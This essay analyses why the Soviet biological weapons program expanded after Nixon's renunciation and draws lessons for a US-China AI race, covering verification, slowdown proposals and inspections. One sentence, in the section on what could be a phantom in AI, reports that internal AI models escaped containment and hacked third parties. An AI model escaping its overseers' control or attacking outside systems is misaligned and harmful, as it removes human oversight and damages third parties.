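Other countries' programs began in similar ways. Cross and Carus find that influential scientific advisers were decisive in Britain, Canada, Japan, South Africa and the United States, among others. These advisers rarely had a clear military use in mind, and in some cases the search for one began only after the program had. During the Second World War, American officials used poor intelligence about German germ weapons to justify their program, although that intelligence was not really the reason it began. If Zilinskas is right about Smirnov and Ovchinnikov, talk of an American threat served a similar purpose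 in Moscow a generation later.

### Copying, war plans and secrecy

The Soviet military also habitually copied American technology. Zilinskas draws extensively on interviews from the early 1990s in which former planners described most new Soviet weapons as reactions to American ones. General Andrian Danilevich said that chemical weapons had lost much of their importance in the nuclear age, but that the Soviet Union still could not accept American superiority in them, and so matched everything the Americans had. A military that thought this way might have pursued biological weapons without expecting them to be very useful.

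But those interviews were mostly about nuclear weapons, and Zilinskas notes that the words "biology" and "biological" do not appear in the two volumes that report them. A habit of following the Americans might also have led the Soviet military to give up biological weapons when the Americans did. It would have led them to expand their program only if they thought the Americans were still making such weapons, or if they were copying American biology rather than American weapons policy. Copying continued after the renunciation. The end of the American program made its secrets easier to get, and the Federation of American Scientists' review reports that the Soviet program drew on weapons documents that the United States declassified in the 1970s.

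The General Staff had its own reasons for the expansion, which came from war planning. In the early 1970s it believed that the overall balance of power favored the United States and that the Soviet Union would come out of a nuclear war in worse condition. Zilinskas suggests that planners saw disease as a way to weaken the American survivors and reduce that disadvantage. The General Staff also worried about China. Soviet and Chinese troops had fought on the border in 1969, and Danilevich recalled that the General Staff held three exercises in the Far East for every one in the West. A significant share of the former weapons scientists named China as the target, because of its much larger population.

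None of these scientists had access to war plans, so they were passing on guesses and things they had heard from military colleagues. Leitenberg and Zilinskas could not determine whom the weapons were for. Cross and Carus find so little information about Soviet doctrine that they question whether the military ever worked out how to use biological weapons on the battlefield. War planning may therefore have been one of the justifications that came after the program began, although the fear of China was real.

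Finally, Soviet leaders had good reason to think they could keep the program secret. According to Smithson, Biopreparat's director, Yuri Kalinin, described biological weapons as a surprise advantage that cost a small fraction of what other arms did. Zilinskas argues that much of their value came from secrecy, because a country cannot prepare defenses against weapons it doesn't know about.

This motive fits badly with a purely reactive race. A state that arms to deter a rival has to let the rival know it can retaliate, which the Soviet Union did not do. Surprise is also more useful against a country that has closed its program and let its expertise disperse than against one working on the same weapons.

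Secrecy alone doesn't rule out a reactive motive. The wartime Allied programs were secret, and Cross and Carus say the programs were meant for retaliation if Germany used germ weapons first. After 1972 the Soviet Union also had to hide its program because it had signed a treaty against such weapons. A Soviet planner could even have believed in a secret American program and hoped to surprise the Americans with better weapons. But once surprise was a goal, planners had a reason to expand the Soviet program whether or not the Americans had one.

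### Would it have happened anyway?

Zilinskas calls distrust of Nixon's decision "an important factor" in Soviet policy, but in his closing list of six factors he mentions it only under the third, as something the biologists claimed. The table shows how much each factor depended on officials believing that the American program continued.

| Factor in the Soviet decision | Did it depend on disbelieving Nixon? |
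|---|---|
| An older program already had staff and institutes to build on | No |
| The civilian biotechnology industry could provide cover | No |
| Leading biologists told the Politburo that the country needed new techniques to match American work | Partly: they wanted money for biology, but used the American threat to get it |
| The military was eager to acquire new Western technology | Partly: progress in American civilian biology might have been enough |
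| Biological weapons seemed useful in a war with the United States or China | Very little, and not at all for China |
| The program could probably stay secret | No: surprise was worth more if the Americans had stopped |

Several of these factors, such as an institute or a cover story, made an expansion easier but do not explain why a government would spend a fortune on weapons. The motives on the list are the biologists' ambitions, the military's desire for new technology, and its war plans. All of them could have persisted even if Soviet officials had generally believed Nixon was sincere.

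Brezhnev may have had another motive. A published account quotes him telling the Politburo in 1971 that the Soviet Union should go along with the capitalists for a while to get their credits and technology, continue its huge military programs, and gain the upper hand by the mid-1980s. Zilinskas suggests that a secret biological program would have helped him show critics of better relations with Washington that he was not going soft. If so, he was seeking an advantage, whether or not he thought the Americans already had one.

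The strongest argument that disbelief mattered is that, if enough military officers wanted to close the program, the claim that the Americans were cheating could have decided the debate. But Zilinskas is inconsistent about how much resistance there was. When discussing Smirnov, he describes General Staff officers who opposed continuing the program but could be won over by false intelligence. In his list of factors, he says there was probably no opposition in the General Staff to gaining new weapons through biotechnology. These accounts could both be true if the officers disliked the old weapons but were keen on the new ones. In that case, Ovchinnikov may have persuaded them with the science, and the accusation against Nixon would have mattered less.

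The program's later growth also suggests that it did not depend on an ongoing American threat. Soviet intelligence apparently never found a secret American program, yet Smithson, citing Alibek, writes that Gorbachev approved a billion-dollar five-year plan for biological weapons in 1987. By then the program probably had enough money, staff and protectors to sustain itself. Cross and Carus attribute the few large military programs since 1945 mainly to internal politics, bureaucracy and perceived threats, but they concede that the original motives are unknown in most cases.

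The Soviet program would probably have expanded somewhat even if everyone in Moscow had believed Nixon. Ovchinnikov would still have wanted money for biology, the border with China would have been just as tense, and an American withdrawal would have made a secret Soviet lead more valuable. But Smirnov would have lost his most convenient answer to the sceptics and might have had to settle for a smaller program or wait longer for a large one.

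## What the episode supports in arguments about an AI race

A phantom race is a build-up that a country justifies by pointing to a rival program that does not exist or is far smaller than believed. If the Soviet expansion was one, it could be a warning to governments that hear that a competitor is racing to build powerful AI. The argument goes like this:

1. A state believes that its rival is running a program.
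2. The rival is not running one.
3. The state cannot check.
4. The belief causes the state to build up.
5. So an unverifiable claim that a rival is racing is a poor ground for racing.

No known published work makes this whole argument from the Soviet case to AI. It combines points that several writers make separately, and the Soviet case supports some of its steps much better than others.

### Testing the argument

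The strongest premise is that the American program had ended. Soviet intelligence apparently never found a secret program, and the known breach of Nixon's order involved a few grams of toxin.

It is much less certain that Soviet leaders believed the US program continued. Many scientists and ordinary planners probably did, but the people who ran the Soviet program may have used the claim as a pretext. A defender of the argument can reply that it holds even if the leaders were insincere. If General Smirnov knew that the Americans had stopped and said otherwise, the claim still helped him, because the people he had to persuade could not check it. But the lesson is then somewhat different, because an official who gains from a build-up may say that the rival is racing whether or not it is. If he is equally likely to say so either way, then by Bayes' rule his statement should not change anyone's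 mind.

Moscow lacked good means of checking whether the United States had given up its biological weapons, partly by its own choice. Soviet diplomats helped remove even the limited provision for investigations in the British draft of the Biological Weapons Convention. A government with a secret program could hardly demand to inspect American laboratories without opening its own. So when a government says it can't verify what a rival is doing, it is fair to ask what checks it has offered to accept.

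The weakest premise is that Soviet disbelief in the US renunciation caused the build-up. The Soviet program would probably have grown somewhat anyway, because biologists wanted money and planners wanted a secret advantage. At most, the case shows that a false claim about a rival can help enlarge a program that powerful people already want.

Even if every premise were true, the conclusion would not follow from them alone, because a government can sensibly prepare for a threat it thinks unlikely. Suppose that racing does 1 unit of harm, that being caught unprepared by a real rival does 10, and that racing completely prevents this second harm. Then racing is worthwhile whenever the chance that the rival is racing is above 10 percent. At 20 percent, racing prevents 2 units of expected harm, twice as much as it causes.

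But this calculation leaves out the rival's reaction. Suppose there is a 50 percent chance that racing provokes an idle rival into racing too, and that the resulting race does 5 units of harm. The expected harm from racing is then 1 + 0.8 × 0.5 × 5 = 3, more than the 2 it prevents. The numbers are invented, but the calculation shows the two questions people disagree on: how bad it would be to fall behind, and how likely racing is to create the competitor one fears. The Soviet case helps little with the second question, because the Soviet program was secret and could not provoke the Americans until they discovered it.

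### The opposite mistake

While Soviet scientists were hearing about an American program that no longer existed, the other parties to the BWC had no way to expose the real Soviet program. Its size stayed hidden until a defector described it in 1989. Someone could have correctly said in 1980 that nobody had proved a huge Soviet program existed, even though it did.

The episode therefore gives reason to distrust both claims that a rival is racing and a rival's unverified promise to stop. Anyone who tells only half the story can use it to argue for or against an AI race. Both are reasons for verification, which could have given honest Soviet doubters better evidence and made cheating harder for everyone else. It would not have satisfied Soviet leaders who wanted a secret advantage. Daley (2026) argues more generally in *Proving the Negative*, an article on AI and arms control, that verification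 cannot create a shared interest in restraint where there isn't one.

The United States also had nuclear weapons to fall back on if it was wrong about Soviet restraint, and Nixon reportedly told an aide that he would use them to answer a germ attack. There may be no such fallback in AI. Daley observes that some nuclear agreements rested partly on both sides accepting that they were vulnerable, whereas an AI lead might turn into a lasting monopoly. People who expect such a monopoly have more reason to fear a hidden rival, while those who mainly fear that AI will escape human control have more reason to fear an unnecessary race.

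### How writers on AI have used the history

The Soviet program came up in a 2025 exchange about the Global Call for AI Red Lines, an appeal for international limits on dangerous AI. Its supporters had cited the BWC as proof that rivals can cooperate despite deep distrust. A reader objected that the treaty had no verification and that the Soviet Union had expanded its program immediately after signing. The decision to expand probably came before the signing, which makes the treaty an even weaker example of cooperation. The supporters replied that they knew about this problem and had mentioned enforcement and verification in their text for that reason. They thought that an inspectorate for AI companies, modeled on the International Atomic Energy Agency, would already help a great deal.

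The reader had also quoted a blog post about what former Soviet biologists remembered. Some recalled intelligence officers hinting that the Americans were probably cheating too, since a treaty without verification would otherwise have been pointless. If officers did reason this way, the lack of inspections gave them a new reason for suspicion as well as leaving their existing suspicions unanswered. The false belief that the Americans were cheating therefore came up in the exchange, but the participants argued about how to design a treaty, not whether to trust claims about a race.

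Daley draws on a different Cold War case, the negotiations over a ban on all nuclear tests. In early 1963, the Soviet Union offered three on-site inspections a year, and the United States wanted seven. Seismologists could not always tell an underground test from an earthquake, and each number reflected how much uncertainty that government would accept, not a technical calculation. The treaty signed later that year did not ban underground tests, the kind that needed intrusive inspection. Daley expects similar trouble with AI, because inspections that provide more assurance may also expose more secrets.

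Suspicion could also spread from AI to biological weapons, Nathan Paxton argues in *Trump-Xi Summit*, published in September 2026 by the Nuclear Threat Initiative, a security nonprofit. Drawing on Robert Jervis's work on misperception, he writes that if Americans talk about locking China out of a technology that they say could end humanity, Chinese leaders may see a threat whatever reassurance Washington offers. They may then revise their view of whether the United States intends to develop biological weapons. Such a fear would be hard to dispel because biological tools have both peaceful and military uses. Paxton presents this as a possibility and does not claim that Chinese officials already believe it. The Soviet case makes it more plausible, since many Soviet scientists accepted a claim about American germ weapons without seeing any evidence.

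### The missile gap

In the late 1950s, American defense officials and politicians warned of a "missile gap" in the Soviet Union's favor. The claim helped John F. Kennedy win the presidency and justified a large military build-up. New intelligence then showed that the Soviet Union had only four intercontinental missiles, while the United States had dozens.

*China Hawks are Manufacturing an AI Arms Race*, a November 2024 article in the newsletter Obsolete, compares the episode with claims that China was racing to build artificial general intelligence (AGI), or AI that at least matches people at every kind of mental work. The article criticizes the US-China Economic and Security Review Commission, which had just urged Congress to fund an AGI program modeled on the Manhattan Project. One commissioner, Jacob Helberg, told Reuters that China was racing toward AGI. But the commission's 793-page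 report mentioned AGI only a handful of times, always when recommending that the United States race for it, and gave no evidence of a Chinese race.

This is a fair criticism of the report. The article does not claim that China had no such project, and the commission's silence would not have justified that claim. The article is also two years old. *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI* (Finke, 2026) puts American models only about seven months ahead of Chinese ones. A country that close behind is clearly competing, whatever its government's ultimate aim.

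The missile gap is in some ways a better comparison for AI than the renunciation is. The Soviet Union was building missiles, just as China is building AI, and the Americans were mistaken about the number. They could correct the error once they had a way to count the missiles. Germ laboratories are much harder to count, so the Soviet biological program is the better comparison for work that leaves few outward signs.

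The Obsolete article also reprints a comment by the pseudonymous writer Gwern about the original Manhattan Project. Gwern argues that its leaders should have reconsidered once it was obvious that Germany and Japan had no real rival project. They built the bomb anyway and gave other countries, especially the Soviet Union, a reason to want one.

### What could be a phantom in AI?

The United States and China are both openly building AI, so China's AI industry is not imaginary in the way that the American biological weapons program was after 1969. But a secret government project, an intention to use AI for domination, or a lead that one side supposedly has over the other could be imaginary.

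Outsiders can check some claims about a rival's AI program. Daley points out that data centers and their power sources are visible physical infrastructure. Soviet germ plants, by contrast, could pass for ordinary biotechnology. If a claim implies an enormous data center and nobody can find one, that is decent evidence against the claim.

A better training method, or a model that a company uses only internally, is much harder to observe. Models that outsiders can't test also matter, because the Center for American Progress, a Washington think tank, refers to recent incidents in which internal models escaped containment and hacked third parties. A survey that finds no secret project could also be out of date within the year. Finke cites a frontier data center that took only about four months to build.

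Companies also race for customers and profits. An American company might keep racing against other American companies even if everyone agreed that China was far behind. A Chinese threat can still be useful to it, much as an American threat was useful to Smirnov. According to *US AI ‘slow down vs no moratorium’ is not real conflict* (Qi, 2026), published in China's *Global Times*, House Speaker Mike Johnson said in September 2026 that a moratorium on AI development would make the United States lose its edge over China, and that AI companies could regulate themselves. Johnson's claim may be true, but companies that want less regulation would welcome it even if it were false, so their agreement adds little support.

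The two cases also differ in how much a country gives up by stopping. Nixon renounced weapons that his advisers considered nearly useless. AI has great commercial and military value, so rivals would have better reason to doubt a country that said it had stopped developing it.

### The 2026 debate over slowing down

In September 2026, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called on AI companies to slow down, and OpenAI's Sam Altman and Elon Musk expressed similar views. Neither the US nor the Chinese government was receptive. According to *Trump and Xi not likely to agree to AI slowdown at meeting* (2026), President Trump said that the only guardrail the country needed was a strong and smart president, and a Chinese foreign ministry spokesman called the American discussion "fear-mongering". Many in China saw the proposal as a way to preserve the American lead. Chinese experts quoted by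 Qi said that the Americans who wanted to slow down and those who refused to stop shared the goal of containing China.

Suspicion of American calls for an AI slowdown only partly resembles the Soviet reaction to Nixon's renunciation of biological weapons. The United States has not stopped developing AI, so there is no restraint to disbelieve. The suspicion is about motives, and it has some basis, because many of the Americans calling for a slowdown also want the United States to stay ahead.

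AI Frontiers' *Avoiding an AI Arms Race with Assurance Technologies* quotes Vice President JD Vance on the main American worry. Asked by an interviewer whether the United States would pause if the risks became intolerable, he said he didn't know, because China might not pause too. The Soviet case supports this worry well, because the United States stopped and the Soviet Union went on to build the largest program of its kind. Other skeptics doubt that a useful deal is possible. Lewis (2026), in *Negotiating AI Limits and Biological Weapons*, calls proposals for an international agreement on AI-made biological weapons "disconnected from reality".

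Supporters of a slowdown have two main answers. The first is that American restraint would also slow China. AI Futures Project's *How to pace the US frontier* argues that the American models Chinese companies draw on would then be less capable. If so, AI differs from biological weapons, because ending the American weapons program made its secrets easier for Soviet scientists to get. How much China would slow depends on how heavily its developers rely on American models.

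Their other answer is that both countries could slow down together and check on each other. According to AI Frontiers' *An International AI Slowdown Is Ready Whenever Politicians Are*, inspectors working alongside laboratory and data center staff could already make a large unapproved training run very hard to hide, if both governments let them in. Salib (2026), in *How to Make an AI Deal With China*, thinks that China will reject any deal that keeps it permanently second, and that Washington must therefore be ready to use "the threat of throttling" to encourage a mutual one. Daley points out that a country that expects its lead to become permanent also has little reason to accept monitoring that would warn its rival.

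The two governments have agreed on much less. In September they announced a dialogue on AI and a channel for communicating about serious incidents, though it was unclear which incidents would count (Berkowitz, 2026, *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*). Brookings' *How the US and China can cooperate to reduce urgent AI risks* warns against treating the dialogue as an arms control negotiation. At a meeting in Shenzhen in November, Trump opposed global AI rules while Xi Jinping urged the two countries to coordinate on safety (EconoTimes, 2026, *Trump Rejects Global AI Rules as Xi Urges U.S.-China Safety Coordination*).

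Trump and Xi agreed that humans should always be involved in military decisions that use AI, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said in AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026). Unless the agreement includes a way to check how each military makes its decisions, it depends on each side's word, as the Biological Weapons Convention did.

### Checks, signals and bluffs

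Under a more ambitious agreement that Daley describes, the United States and China would have to declare in advance any training run that used more than a set amount of computing power. Laboratories, cloud providers and data center operators would keep tamper-evident records of how they used their chips. A joint office would compare those records with chip inventories and ask for access when they didn't match. This would reduce the risk of surprise and give each government more reliable information than rumor about the other's largest projects, without limiting what either country could build.

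*Verifying International Agreements on AI* (2025) proposes several layers of checks, some built into chips, some outside them, and some that rely on people. These checks include monitoring network traffic, rerunning parts of a declared computation, and whistleblower programs. The Soviet case strongly supports whistleblower programs, because it took a defector to reveal the size of the biological program. An AI agreement could require each country to protect employees who report violations, although a government intent on cheating would try to intimidate them.

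Limits on computing power would also miss some progress because, as Finke notes, models would keep improving through better data and algorithms. Finke also expects that, if the parties can't switch off each other's chips, they would comply mainly to avoid damaging their reputations. The Soviet Union largely avoided that damage while its program stayed hidden, so this deterrent works only to the extent that violators are likely to be caught.

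A country can also act without waiting for an agreement, as Nixon did. Bidgood and Revill compare his renunciation with two later initiatives. In 1985, Mikhail Gorbachev announced a halt to Soviet nuclear tests almost immediately after proposing one privately to Ronald Reagan. American officials took it for propaganda, partly because they thought the Soviet Union had just finished a round of testing and was giving up little. In 1991, George H. W. Bush sent an envoy to brief Gorbachev on planned cuts to American nuclear weapons, then telephoned him before announcing them on television. Gorbachev announced his own cuts within about a week. Bidgood and Revill caution that the personal contact, the good relations between the two men and the size of the cuts could each explain the different responses.

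They advise governments to discuss such steps privately with the rival first, define precisely what the steps cover, and choose steps that require a sacrifice and are hard to reverse. They also recommend showing publicly that the government has kept its promise, even if the rival doesn't believe it. Nixon's renunciation did poorly on some of these counts. Moscow apparently received no private notice, and the United States gave up weapons it hardly wanted.

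A government could tell its rival in advance that it was canceling a large AI data center, then let foreign experts watch the chips leave. That would be expensive and visible. Deleting a model in front of the same experts would show much less, because they could not know whether a copy remained. Even the empty data center would not rule out another one elsewhere, so demonstrative verification works better alongside regular inspections than as a substitute for them.

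Governments and companies should also avoid bluffing about their AI capabilities. If a company hints at a secret breakthrough to impress investors, or a government does so to discourage a rival, officials on the other side could use the hint to justify a larger program. The false reports that the United States fed to Soviet military intelligence carried the same risk and were very hard to take back.
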